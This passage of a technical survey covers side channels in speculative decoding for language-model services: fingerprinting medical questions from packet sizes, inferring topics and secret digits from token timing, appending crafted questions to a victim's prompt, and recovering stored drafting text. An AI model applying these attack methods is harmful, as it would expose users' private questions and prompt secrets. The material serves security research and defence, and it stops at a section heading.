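Some interfaces report acceptance directly, so users don't need to inspect packets. In 2024 OpenAI introduced Predicted Outputs, which lets a user supply text that the response will probably repeat, such as a document that needs small edits. The usage data included separate counts of the predicted tokens that appeared in the response and those that did not. These totals show how much of the prediction was useful, but not where the rejections occurred.

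Ordinary token counts can reveal more if the server reports them often enough. Kimi, a Chinese model service, sends one set of totals at the end of a streamed response if the user requests it. Silicon Flow includes running totals in every chunk, according to Zhang, Wu and colleagues. Its users can subtract one total from the next to find how many tokens each chunk contains. An eavesdropper can't read the totals but can predict their length, with small errors around the point where a total gains another digit.

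Optional fields can make packet sizes more revealing. An API user can often request the logarithm of each token's probability. In one example from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, this number was 0.0 for a nearly certain token and −0.004620472434908152 for a slightly less certain one. The second number is 18 bytes longer, so the packet's size also reflects how predictable the token was.

Operators have access to much more detailed records. NVIDIA's *Per-Request Speculative-Decoding Acceptance* defines a record that includes the number of accepted tokens at each step. For the weather example these would be (2, 4, 0), and adding one to each gives the trace. The record also contains a histogram, which shows how many iterations had zero, two or four accepted tokens but omits their order. The acceptance rate in the record is 0.5, since the target model accepted six of the twelve drafted tokens. Anyone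 who can read such a record in a log or response can get the trace without intercepting traffic.

Server-wide metrics are less revealing because they combine many requests. vLLM provides running totals of drafts, drafted tokens and accepted tokens for Prometheus, a common monitoring program. Dividing accepted tokens by drafts and adding one gives the average number of tokens per iteration. But when a server has only one active request, the change between two readings comes from that request alone, so frequent readings could expose part of its trace.

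SGLang's average acceptance figures appear in its Prometheus metrics, which are off by default, and in the metadata returned with responses, according to its naming guide for developers. A separate status page gives an average for the whole server since it started, according to documentation for an NVIDIA benchmark, so one response hardly changes that average once the server has been running for a while. By default, SGLang accepts connections only from its own machine, so outsiders can reach the status page only if the operator exposes it.

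### What each observer can see

The table applies to servers that stream responses over an encrypted connection. "Cloud provider" covers both companies that run the model themselves and companies that rent machines to customers who run it.

| Observer | What they can see | What they normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | Packet sizes and times, and the addresses of the user's device and the server | The text, the exact token counts, and the contents of usage fields |
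| Ordinary user | The text, message boundaries and timing of their own responses, plus any usage or acceptance data that the API returns | Other users' responses and the engine's internal records |
| Co-tenant | Everything an ordinary user can see, including changes in their own response times caused by other requests, and server-wide metrics if the operator exposes them | Other customers' packets and individual traces |
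| Cloud provider that runs the model | Prompts, responses, drafts and complete traces. If the user's device does the drafting, the provider also receives the rejected drafts | Text that stays on the user's device |
| Cloud provider that only rents out the machine | Packet sizes and times, and the machine's memory unless special hardware encrypts it | The text and traces, if the hardware protection works |

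## Identifying a user's question from packet sizes

If a medical chatbot answers a fixed list of questions, a network eavesdropper can ask it each one, record the packet sizes of the answers, and later compare them with a patient's encrypted traffic. Wei and colleagues tested this kind of query fingerprinting with 50 medical questions and four drafting schemes. At a temperature of 0.3, they identified the right question between 77.6% and 100% of the time, depending on the scheme, compared with 2% for random guessing.

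### How the experiment worked

The questions came from MedAlpaca, a public collection of medical conversations. They cover conditions from sunburn to Ebola and ask about causes, symptoms, prognosis, people at risk or when to seek urgent care. The researchers also prepared a second set of 50 questions, all beginning with "What are the symptoms of", to test whether the attack would still work when the questions had the same form.

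The researchers ran each question 5 to 30 times, recorded the packet size at each iteration, and trained a random forest of 150 decision trees on the recordings. Each tree classifies a recording using a series of simple tests, such as whether the twelfth packet was larger than a certain size, and the forest combines the trees' results. They then ran each question five more times and used the forest to label the 250 new recordings.

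Two earlier measurements on LADE suggested that packet sizes could identify a user's question. Packet size correlated with token count (0.747), and traces of the same question were always more alike (similarity of 0.9 to 1) than traces of different questions (0.4 to 0.8). In the full experiment, which used packet sizes and more runs, the classifier still mislabelled about one LADE trace in twelve at temperature 0.3.

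### Accuracy by drafter and temperature

The table gives the accuracy with 30 recorded traces per question. "Mixed" means the original questions and "symptoms" the uniform set.

| Drafter | Questions | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Mixed | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | Symptoms | 95.2% | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| BiLD | Mixed | about 74% | 52% | about 34% |
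| LADE | Mixed | 91.6% | 68% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Mixed | 77.6% | 44.8% | 24% |

In their summary, Wei and colleagues list 95.2% and 63.6% for BiLD next to the results for the other drafters. These figures appear to come from the symptoms set, because BiLD's results on the mixed set ranged only from 34% to 74%. When tested on the same questions as the other drafters, BiLD was therefore less exposed than LADE.

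LADE ran with TinyLlama 1.1B, REST with Vicuna 7B, BiLD with Llama 2 7B, and EAGLE with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from the target models rather than the drafting methods.

The scores are also subject to sampling error. EAGLE's 77.6% is 194 correct labels out of 250, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way if the traces are independent. It is probably wider, because the five test traces of each question resemble each other. But even EAGLE's lowest score, which corresponds to 60 correct labels, is well above the five or so that chance would produce.

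EAGLE is the most relevant of the four to current services because the standard engines offer it. The attack's accuracy against EAGLE also fell the most as temperature rose, so an operator who runs it at temperature 1.0 exposes much less than one who runs it at 0.3.

### How many recordings the attacker needs

At temperature 0.8, Wei and colleagues needed 4 traces per question for REST, 9 for LADE and 19 for BiLD to reach 90% of their best accuracy. For 50 questions, that is 200, 450 and 950 queries, few enough for an ordinary user of a public chatbot to send.

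Lengthening the list affected the drafters differently. With REST, accuracy stayed close to 100% as the list grew from 5 to 50 questions. With LADE, it fell from 92% to 68%, including a drop of almost nine points between 25 and 50 questions. BiLD started at 48% and ended at 52%, but the 48% represents just 12 correct labels out of 25. The researchers' view that the attack is relatively robust to longer lists fits REST, but LADE's accuracy had not levelled off at 50 questions, and a real service might handle thousands.

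The choice of classifier also mattered. On LADE traces, the random forest scored between 61% and 92%, depending on temperature. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes each question's traces with a bell-shaped distribution, scored between 13% and 54%, and a small neural network scored between 10% and 22%. The researchers attribute the network's poor result to overfitting, meaning that it learned accidental details of its training traces, which numbered at most 1,500. An attacker with more traces might therefore get better results from a neural network.

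The method also worked on 50 questions about health, car and home insurance. Across the four temperatures, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 100% for REST, from 37.6% to 91.6% for BiLD and from 17.2% to 59.2% for LADE. Questions like these could reveal that someone owns a house or has a health problem.

### Packet size and timing on a remote server

Only the EAGLE test used a long-distance connection. Wei and colleagues ran vLLM on a rented A100 chip in the cloud and connected to it from an academic network more than 1,500 miles away. They captured the encrypted packets with Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

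They also used this setup to compare packet size with inter-arrival time, the signal used in Carlini and Nasr's earlier attack. At temperature 0.3, they identified 77.6% of the questions from packet size and 14.4% from timing. At temperature 1.0, they identified 24% from size and 4.8% from timing.

The comparison may have favoured the size attack, because the researchers had altered vLLM to send each token in its own packet, as ChatGPT did, which may have made token counts easier to recover. The task also involved choosing among 50 possibilities, which is much harder than the choice between two for which Carlini and Nasr had reported accuracy of up to 100%. Timing's low score here is therefore little evidence of how well it works on simpler tasks.

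The researchers also estimated accuracy on a busy server. They simulated the load by drawing iteration times from a log-normal distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are very long, instead of sending competing requests to the server. At temperature 0.3, timing accuracy fell to 6.4%, a figure that depends on how well the assumed distribution matches real delays. Size accuracy stayed at 77.6%, and was also unchanged at the other three temperatures, because the simulation did not alter packet sizes.

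### Questions the attacker has not recorded

People rarely phrase a question exactly as an attacker did when training the classifier. Wei and colleagues asked ChatGPT to reword the 50 mixed questions, so that "What causes Boil?" became "What are the main causes of a boil?" They trained the classifier on the original questions and tested it on the reworded questions. At temperature 0.8, accuracy was 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST.

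Most of the fingerprint seems to come from the wording of a particular answer rather than its meaning. Rewording the questions reduced accuracy from 68% to 18.8% for LADE and from 99.6% to 40% for REST, but would have made little difference if meaning were the main factor. The remaining accuracy is still 9 to 20 times the chance level. The researchers had concluded that the traces reflect the meaning of the prompt and response rather than the structure of the prompt, because the attack worked about as well or better on the symptoms set than on the mixed set. But questions that begin with the same words can still have very different answers. A list of sunburn symptoms and a list of heart attack symptoms contain different words and probably differ in length, so a classifier could tell them apart even if the traces did not reflect meaning.

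In this test, unlike the earlier ones, higher temperatures helped the attacker slightly. According to the researchers, recordings made at a low temperature vary so little that the classifier overfits to them. Training on more varied recordings helps it classify answers it has not seen.

In a harder test, the attacker did not know the questions at all. The researchers had GPT-4o list 50 diseases that people commonly ask chatbots about, and trained the classifier on questions about the symptoms of each. They then tested it on the mixed set, counting a guess as correct if another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged that the guessed disease and the real one had similar symptoms. Accuracy was 23% to 25% for LADE and BiLD and 35% to 36% for REST, and changed little between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.8.

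Choosing a disease at random from the attacker's list would be correct 6% of the time, because some diseases on the two lists share symptoms. Three or four diseases on the attacker's list each share symptoms with five or six test diseases, so always guessing the same one of these, without looking at any traffic, would be correct 10% to 12% of the time. The attack was still about two to three times as accurate as a 12% guess. However, the attacker's list was less independent of the test than the description suggests. Both lists contain "What are the symptoms of Common cold?", and both ask about the symptoms of heart failure, coronary disease and athlete's foot in slightly different words. These four questions make up 8% of the test.

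### How much comes from token counts alone

Packet sizes also reflect word length. To separate this signal from the token counts, Wei and colleagues repeated their tests with every token padded to the same length, so that a packet's size depended only on how many tokens it held. The table compares the results at temperature 0.3.

| Drafter | Questions | Ordinary packet sizes | Token counts only |
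|---|---|---|---|
| LADE | Mixed | 91.6% | 51.6% |
| BiLD | Mixed | about 74% | 67.6% |
| BiLD | Symptoms | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| REST | Mixed | 100% | 24% |

On the symptoms set, token counts alone gave 41.2% accuracy for LADE and 25.6% for REST. The researchers conclude that hiding the length of individual tokens is not enough to stop the attack, and the results for LADE and BiLD support this.

REST's result is more surprising. It was the easiest drafter to attack using ordinary packet sizes, which the researchers attribute to its unusually stable pattern of accepted drafts. But if that pattern were also distinctive, token counts alone would have identified the questions. Perhaps REST's counts repeat from run to run but differ too little between questions, in which case word lengths provided most of the information. BiLD leaked the most through speculation itself. The counts-only test did not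 include EAGLE, so it is unclear how much of EAGLE's 77.6% came from token counts.

Counts alone revealed little about reworded questions. At temperature 0.3, accuracy for the three drafters was between 6.4% and 8.4%, or 16 to 21 correct labels, compared with five expected by chance. Alone, this result would suggest that speculation reveals which recorded answer a user received but hardly anything about its subject.

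### Tests on newer systems

Zhang, Wu and colleagues got a different result with newer models and much more data. They used several thousand traces from each service to try to infer which of ten subjects a conversation was about. In the medical test, each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked which disease from a given list fitted best. In the legal test, the subject was the type of contract clause. Prompts on the same subject differed, so the attacker did not need to have recorded the victim's exact question.

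The table gives their accuracy from token counts alone. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| System | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with Qwen3-32B, drafts of six tokens | 77.7% | 64.9% |
| vLLM with Qwen3-32B, drafts of three tokens | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek's chatbot, with multi-token prediction | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o's API | 11.0% | 10.1% |

Nearly all of GPT-4o's packets contained two tokens, whatever the text. An observer could still estimate each answer's length from the traces, but the classifier did no better than chance. Answer length is therefore less likely to explain the other systems' high scores, although GPT-4o's answers were much shorter than DeepSeek's.

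The vLLM and DeepSeek scores indicate that token counts can reveal both a conversation's subject and a particular recorded answer. They also extend the evidence to a 32-billion-parameter model and to multi-token prediction, which several current models use. The DeepSeek test ran on a live service with other customers, and ordinary batching and network noise did not hide the pattern. But the researchers built the prompts from structured data, which probably made conversations on one subject more alike than real ones. They also derived some traces from the text the services returned, so an eavesdropper who saw only the packets might do somewhat worse.

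Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) also tested vLLM and inferred private attributes in medical and financial applications with 71% to 92% accuracy. Their attack estimates token sizes and whether the server used an optimisation such as speculative decoding to produce the tokens, so speculative decoding accounts for only part of the result.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 50-question experiment, or a fingerprinting test of DFlash or DSpark, the drafters that the main engines adopted in 2026. *Speedbumps* cites the Toronto results but does not test them again. *Mistletoe* (2026) also cites them, but it studies prompt changes that make the target model reject most drafts while leaving its response largely the same. Two prompts with similar answers can therefore have very different traces, which may complicate fingerprinting.

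Three of the four drafters in the fingerprinting study were research prototypes. In *Speculative Decoding: Performance or Illusion?*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier measurements of speculative decoding's speed for also relying on research prototypes, and for using unrealistically small batches. The models in the fingerprinting study had at most eight billion parameters. Larger models may write longer answers, which would give an eavesdropper more iterations to compare but also more opportunities for two runs to diverge.

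### Closed lists and real conversations

The fingerprinting tests also used only questions that were on the attacker's list or closely related to something on it. This matches the situation Wei and colleagues describe, in which an operator has restricted a chatbot to set topics. On a general chatbot, most conversations would have nothing to do with the list, but the classifier would still assign each one to one of the 50 questions.

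Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a particular listed question, and the classifier recognises it 77.6% of the time. If the classifier spreads the other 999 conversations evenly over the 50 labels, about 20 will receive that question's label by mistake. Only about one in 27 conversations with that label would be a real match. An attacker could improve these odds by ignoring uncertain matches, but the published accuracy does not show by how much.

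Most related work has the same limitation. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 interactions with ten small open models and also used a random forest. They identified which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. Their classifier combines packet sizes, timing, bursts and order, so the result does not show how much speculation alone reveals. They also assume that the attacker knows where each interaction begins and ends. They note that in the older field of identifying websites from encrypted traffic, later studies of real traffic showed that laboratory accuracy may not carry over to realistic conditions.

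The Toronto group also classified single answers to stand-alone questions. In a longer conversation, the model's second answer depends on the first exchange. Covering every ordered pair from a list of 50 questions would take 2,500 sets of recordings instead of 50, and users often add details, such as their age or medication, that no attacker could record in advance. But several questions about the same illness would give an eavesdropper several traces to combine. The published experiments do not measure which effect is stronger.

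## Inferring topics and prompt secrets from response timing

An eavesdropper who records only the arrival times of packets can learn something about a conversation. Carlini and Nasr first demonstrated this in October 2024. They could distinguish medical conversations from programming conversations on open systems, and could tell which of two prompts a user had sent to GPT-3.5 or Claude 3. They also found a way to answer yes-or-no questions about a secret number in someone else's prompt. Classical timing attacks often depend on differences of microseconds, which are hard to measure over a network. A language model can take a fraction of a second to write one token, so its timing differences are much easier to measure.

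Their commercial results come from models that the providers have since replaced. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and for the June 2023 and April 2024 versions of GPT-4. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Opus from its own platforms on 5 January 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. The results show what was possible on real services in 2024, but we can't infer from them how much current services leak.

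### Telling two prompts apart

The basic attack is query fingerprinting with only two possible prompts, using timing instead of packet sizes. In the first phase, the attacker sends each prompt to the service repeatedly, typically 100 times, and trains a classifier on the two sets of gaps between tokens. If one prompt always gets faster responses, comparing the average gap with a threshold is enough. Otherwise the attacker can fit a statistical model, such as a Gaussian mixture, to each set.

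In the second phase, the attacker records the gaps in the victim's encrypted traffic and checks which of the two sets they fit better. To make fewer mistakes, the attacker can ignore cases where the two fits are close.

Carlini and Nasr first tried this on a server they controlled, with the victim on a separate cloud machine and an encrypted connection between them. They limited responses to 150 tokens so that length could not reveal the answer. They tested five methods of speeding up generation. Their two lists differ slightly, but both include speculative decoding with a small draft model; SpecInfer, which uses several small draft models; and Medusa, which adds prediction layers to the target model.

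One prompt asked for 50 random numbers and the other for the first 50 numbers in order. The attack identified the prompt correctly nearly 100% of the time with every method. This pair is close to ideal for an attacker, because almost any drafter can continue a sequence of consecutive numbers and none can reliably predict random ones. The answers to most pairs of real questions differ much less in predictability.

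### Medical advice or programming help

In a harder test, the attacker did not know the wording of the conversations in advance. The simulated user either listed symptoms and asked for medical advice or described a programming task and asked for help. ChatGPT then played the user for eight more rounds, replying to the model under attack. Carlini and Nasr trained the classifier on one set of conversations and tested it on another.

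By the end of these conversations, the classifier identified the topic 89.5% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up method, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose considerably as the conversation went on, as one would expect if each response adds some evidence. If nine responses were each 80% reliable and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time. Responses in one conversation are not really independent, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

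The differences between methods are hard to interpret, as Carlini and Nasr warn, because several methods required different underlying models. They also report no comparison with the speed-up methods turned off, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from those methods rather than from other differences in how the server delivered the two kinds of text. As in the fingerprinting tests, the classifier had no option for conversations about anything else.

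### Tests on ChatGPT and Claude

Carlini and Nasr then looked for signs that commercial services generated some text faster than other text. They timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's responses to easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and hard ones, such as writing a program to check whether a number is prime.

| GPT-4 version | Speed on easy text compared with hard text |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | No difference |
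| November 2023 and January 2024 previews | About 10% faster |
| April 2024 | Twice as fast |

The attack also succeeded more often with each new version and, within each model family, on larger models. Carlini and Nasr suspect that newer versions used more optimisation, but they could not measure this from outside.

They next repeated the two-prompt test with random and consecutive numbers. On GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model least vulnerable to the attack, the classifier was still right 94.7% of the time on 500 new queries after training on 250 queries for each prompt. With a stricter threshold, it could find half of the target prompts with no false alarms.

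False alarms could still happen. If half of the 500 test queries used each prompt, a true false-alarm rate of about 1.2% could have produced none in the test. At that rate, false alarms would outnumber real matches if the target prompt were rare.

Claude 3 Opus looked much safer at first, with an attack success rate of only 60%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. If the seventh and eighth tokens share a packet in one recording but not in another, every later gap in the first recording lines up with the wrong gap in the second.

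Carlini and Nasr solved this problem using packet sizes. Each token had its own wrapper, so the sizes formed distinct clusters according to the number of tokens in the packet. The researchers fitted a bell-shaped curve to each cluster to estimate the token counts. They could then compare the timing of the same token across recordings, and the success rate rose to 100%. The corrected attack depends on packet size as well as timing, so hiding the sizes would make the correction much harder.

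### Topic and language on the ChatGPT website

The tests above used the companies' APIs. The ChatGPT website adds its own software between the model and the user, which could distort the timing. Carlini and Nasr tested the website too, using a program to operate it while they recorded the encrypted traffic.

For the topic test, they asked 40 medical and programming questions, each 20 times. For the language test, they requested three-paragraph stories in ten languages, 300 times per language. They used only the first 400 packets of each response, again to prevent the classifier from relying on length.

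The Gaussian mixture model that had worked on the API did poorly here, with success rates below 30%. A small neural network, which used packet sizes as well as timing, did better:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or programming question | 79% | 82% | 50% |
| Language of the story, out of ten | 49% | 48% | 10% |

The topic results come from single responses. Carlini and Nasr did not test longer conversations on the website because automating them was too difficult. Accuracy at identifying languages varied widely around the average, with German, Russian and Chinese much easier to identify than most others.

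The topic scores may be somewhat too high. Carlini and Nasr do not say how they split the recordings between training and testing. If repeats of one question appeared in both sets, the network could have recognised individual questions instead of learning how the two topics differ.

### Is speculative decoding the cause?

These experiments show that response timing depended on the content of the conversation, but not that speculative decoding was the reason, because neither company had disclosed which methods it used. Carlini and Nasr point out that the exact method does not matter for the attack.

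Some of the evidence is consistent with speculative decoding. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took equally long for easy and hard requests, so the timing difference in later versions probably came from a change in the model or the way OpenAI ran it. Speculative decoding could also explain the size of the difference. With four-token drafts, the constant-rate formula gives 4.10 tokens per iteration for an acceptance rate of 0.9 and 1.94 for a rate of 0.5, which would make easy text about twice as fast. When GPT-3.5 listed numbers in order, its timing changed at about the 50th token, and Carlini and Nasr saw a delay followed by two very fast tokens, which is the pattern an iteration yielding three tokens would produce.

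But other methods could produce the same measurements. Mixture of depths, for example, lets a model skip some layers for tokens that need less computation, so easy text comes out faster without any drafting. A server that sends tokens in groups for reasons unrelated to drafting also produces delays followed by bursts.

Timing can also reveal topics for other reasons. Pouryousef and colleagues used response timing alone to identify which of six kinds of prompt had been sent, and were right 55.4% of the time, more than three times the rate for guessing. They attribute the leakage to differences in how the responses are structured and how the models generate them, but note that their measurements cannot separate token generation time from delays in serving and sending the tokens. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers topics from the packet sizes and timing of streamed responses, without assuming any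 particular speed-up method.

Total response time can reveal the user's language, because the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes attacks that exploit such differences, including one that succeeded 74.7% of the time against GPT-4o over the internet. Total length cannot explain the results from the ChatGPT website, because of the cut-off at 400 packets, but other differences between languages might, such as the number of bytes in a typical token.

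Carlini and Nasr suggested that later research could try to identify a provider's methods from outside. *Leaky Language Models* (Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram, 2026) reports an attack that uses the timing of individual tokens to detect whether a provider uses speculative decoding. Wei and colleagues did not need to identify the method because they ran their own servers with known drafters. The cause of a leak matters most to operators, since turning off speculative decoding would not stop a leak that comes from something else.

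### How long a timing signature lasts

Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers for four models on one day and kept testing them for a month to measure how quickly an attacker's recordings become outdated.

| Model | Accuracy over the month |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet | Stayed high |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Declined gradually |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stayed high, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing |

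The sudden drop suggests that OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-3.5. The gradual decline is harder to explain. OpenAI may have been making small adjustments every day, or the number of GPT-4 users may have changed.

Classifiers for other kinds of encrypted traffic lose accuracy just as unevenly over time. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) tested a method for identifying online services from their traffic on an internet provider's network. Over three weeks, its score fell by about 10 percentage points on one dataset but did not noticeably decline on another. *SEROA* (2026) cites evaluations in which tests that mixed older and newer traffic greatly overestimated a classifier's performance on future traffic. An attacker therefore cannot assume that a classifier will stay as accurate as it was on the first day.

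An attacker can deal with this by making new recordings, and 500 queries cost little. Old traffic is harder to analyse. Someone who stores a victim's encrypted packets today and wants to interpret them next year needs recordings of the service as it runs today, which can't be made once the provider has changed the service or retired the model.

### Adding text to the victim's prompt

In all of these attacks, the eavesdropper only watches. Carlini and Nasr also consider an active attacker, who can add text to the victim's prompt and measure how long the response takes, but cannot read the rest of the prompt or the response. They compare this to "blind" SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database but cannot see the results, and infers them from side effects such as delays.

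In the simplest active attack, the attacker has a list of questions that includes the victim's prompt. Carlini and Nasr used 1,000 questions from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for language models. They also wrote 100 additions to the prompt, such as requests to answer briefly or speak like a pirate. The attacker makes the victim's device send the same secret question repeatedly, with a different addition each time. For each addition, a separate classifier estimates which question best fits the timing, and the attacker combines the estimates.

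With all 100 additions, this method identified the right question every time for each of the five speed-up methods. When Carlini and Nasr ignored network delays, 20 additions were enough. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely questions requires about 10 bits of information, so each response needs to provide an average of only 0.1 bits with 100 additions, or 0.5 bits with 20.

The preparation is more demanding because the attacker has to record responses for every combination of question and addition. That is 100,000 responses, or 10 million tokens at 100 tokens each. This total grows in proportion to the length of the list, so the method cannot search every possible phone number or credit card number.

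### Turning a rejection into an answer

For secrets not on a short list, Carlini and Nasr exploited the difference in ability between the drafter and the target model. Suppose the prompt contains a secret number and an instruction not to reveal it. The attacker adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether the first digit is 7. If the target model answers correctly but the drafter always answers "no", the target model rejects the first drafted token only when the correct answer is "yes".

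| Secret number | Drafter's answer | Target model's answer | First drafted token | Second token of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 482 | No | No | Accepted | Ready together with the first |
| 731 | No | Yes | Rejected | Ready one iteration later |

The attacker can tell which case applies from the delay before the second token, because after a rejection that token has to wait for another iteration. One rejection therefore gives the attacker at most one bit of information about the secret.

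On a server that sends one message per iteration, as vLLM does by default, the gap before the second message would be about the same in both cases. The attacker would have to look at the size of the first message instead, since it would contain either one token or several.

The method works only if the drafter gets the question wrong. If both models answer correctly, the target model accepts the first token whatever the secret is, so an attacker learns nothing from the timing. The obvious wording, "Is the first digit in the number X?", had this problem and produced a useful timing difference only 56.2% of the time.

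To find better wordings, Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o rephrase the question, tested each version on 1,000 random numbers, and repeated the process with the ten best. After ten rounds and about 900 candidates, the success rate reached 97.2%. The best question was "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?" The small model always output "no", while the large one was right about 97% of the time. The rephrasing cost about 20 cents, and the testing took less than an hour on one A100 chip.

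If "yes" and "no" are equally likely and both kinds of error are equally common, an answer that is right 56.2% of the time carries 0.01 bits of information, while one that is right 97.2% of the time carries 0.82 bits. The new wording therefore made each question about 70 times as informative.

These figures are for a 7-billion-parameter target model with a drafter of 1.5 or 2 billion parameters (the paper gives both sizes). With a 70-billion-parameter target and a 7-billion-parameter drafter, the success rate was 99.3%, so a larger drafter does not necessarily protect the secret if the target model is also larger.

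### From one digit to a whole secret

Carlini and Nasr obtained the 97.2% by querying the two models directly and checking whether their answers would cause a timing difference. It is therefore not a measured success rate for an attack over a network, and it does not include network noise or delays caused by other users. The reported questions also concern only the first digit of a number between 1 and 1,000.

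Carlini and Nasr suggest that repeating the method for each digit could recover phone numbers and credit card numbers, but they report no success rate for recovering a complete number. If all ten digits are equally likely, trying them one at a time takes an average of 5.4 questions per digit, or about 86 for a 16-digit card number. If each answer were right 97.2% of the time and the errors were independent, all 86 would be right about 9% of the time.

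Repeating a question would reduce errors from network noise, but not always the models' own errors. At temperature zero, a model that misreads a question will usually misread it the same way again, so the attacker would need several different wordings. Carlini and Nasr suggest instead using the questions to narrow the possibilities to a few thousand, then identifying the right one with the list-based attack. That would require hundreds of thousands of recordings if the attacker again used 100 additions.

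The type of drafter probably matters as well. The experiments used a separate small model, which has to compute the answer on its own. EAGLE and multi-token prediction use the target model's internal representations, which may already contain the correct answer when drafting starts. If they do, the drafter would produce the correct answer and the timing difference would disappear. No one appears to have tested this attack on these drafters.

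*Speedbumps* provides some indirect evidence. Its attacks add text that makes the target model reject more drafts. When the researchers restricted how much the added text could change the target model's output, most of the attacks lost much of their effect. The main exception was an attack on a separate small drafter. This attack still reduced tokens per iteration by 12% to 16%. The researchers attribute this to the drafter reading the added text itself, which lets an attacker mislead it without affecting the target model as much.

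### Searching with gradients

Carlini and Nasr also tried to generate the added text automatically, assuming that the attacker has complete copies of both models. They used GCG, a search method that calculates how each token affects a measurable goal, then replaces tokens to get closer to it. For the goal, they used the difference between the probabilities that the target model and the drafter gave to a chosen answer, such as "yes". They could not use response time directly, because it jumps between "fast" and "slow" and gives the search no direction.

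The search worked when the victim's prompt came from a small, known set, and it took fewer than 100 steps and less than 30 minutes on one A100 GPU. But it never found text that reliably revealed a digit across a large range of secret numbers.

Carlini and Nasr conclude that the search failed because the methods of the time were too weak. Suitable text does exist, since the rephrased questions already did what the search was supposed to do. The failure therefore does not show that such text is rare or that secrets are safe.

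Search methods based on GCG have since had more success with an easier goal, which is to cause rejections whatever the prompt contains. *Speedbumps* optimised 20 tokens of added text on 12 prompts and then applied them to new prompts. On news summaries, the added text reduced EAGLE-3's average from 5.68 tokens per iteration to 1.77. To steal a secret, an attacker needs text that causes a rejection for some values of the secret and not for others, and *Speedbumps* did not look for such text.

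### How realistic is the required access?

A passive attacker only needs a way to record the victim's packets, for example from a device on the same wireless network, and an account to make the training recordings. But these attacks reveal little, since the published tests distinguish only between two prompts, two topics or ten languages.

The active attack requires much more. The attacker has to put text into the same prompt as the secret, time the response, and repeat this dozens of times while the secret stays the same. The attacker also needs copies of the target model and the drafter, or very similar models, to find questions that only the target model answers correctly.

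An attacker also needs timing only when they cannot read the response. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues point out in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) that assistants now often have calendars, passwords and health records in their prompts, and they show that someone who can read the replies can extract such secrets more directly.

Carlini and Nasr give the example of a malicious company whose research tool sends users' questions to another company's model. The malicious company writes the template around each question and can make the user's device send repeated requests, but it cannot see the question or the response. This situation is possible but unusual, because a company that controls the software on a user's device could normally have it send back the question directly.

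A more plausible case involves an assistant that reads web pages or documents from strangers. *Speedbumps* assumes an attacker who controls such a page, which could also contain a question about the user's data. But the attacker would also have to watch the user's network connection, and the assistant would have to answer the planted question at the start of its response. Summarising the page first would spoil the measurement. So would reasoning before answering, because the drafter could probably take the correct answer from the reasoning.

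Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate, which would hide both the delay before the second token and the timing patterns that the passive attacks use. Even without this defence, the active attack threatens ordinary chatbot users less than the passive attacks do. It matters most for automated systems that keep the same secret in every prompt, accept text from outsiders and answer many requests without anyone checking them.

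## Extracting the stored text and settings used for drafting

Some drafters take their guesses from stored text. Ordinary users can often tell from the responses they receive which guesses were right, so they don't need to intercept anyone's traffic. Wei and colleagues used this to recover text from REST's store and to work out two settings of LADE.

### Why accepted guesses reveal stored text

REST copies its drafts from stored passages that match the end of the response. Suppose a REST server writes the weather forecast from the earlier example, and "with a light breeze," arrives as one group of five tokens. The first four tokens came from the draft and the target model added the comma, so "with a light breeze" must occur in the store.

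A user can read these groups directly if the server sends one message per iteration. Padding the messages would not help, because the user's own software decrypts them and removes the padding.

The target model could have written the same words without a store, so the user learns only that the store also contains them. Security researchers call this membership. It matters little for a common phrase but could matter a great deal for a sentence about a named patient.

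### Recovering text from REST

Wei and colleagues filled REST's store with 120,000 chatbot conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection, and tried three ways of prompting the model. First, they asked for random paragraphs. Second, they asked for paragraphs containing words from a list of the 10,000 most common in English. Third, they asked the model to continue phrases they had already recovered. The table gives the number of different sequences recovered, averaged over three runs.

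| Prompting strategy | After 20 minutes | After three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Common words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Continuing recovered text | 35,000 | 200,000 |

The random strategy slowed from 1,000 new sequences per minute in the first 20 minutes to about 310 per minute afterwards, probably because the model's "random" paragraphs kept repeating the same phrases. A list of words forces more variety.

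Continuing recovered text helps because a recovered phrase is usually part of a longer stored passage. When the model writes the phrase again, REST finds that passage and drafts its next few words. If the model's next words match the draft, the attacker recovers them and can repeat the process from there. The researchers conclude that this feedback amplifies the leak, but it added only about 5% to the total from common words. Most of the improvement over random paragraphs came from the more varied vocabulary.

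### How much private text this exposes

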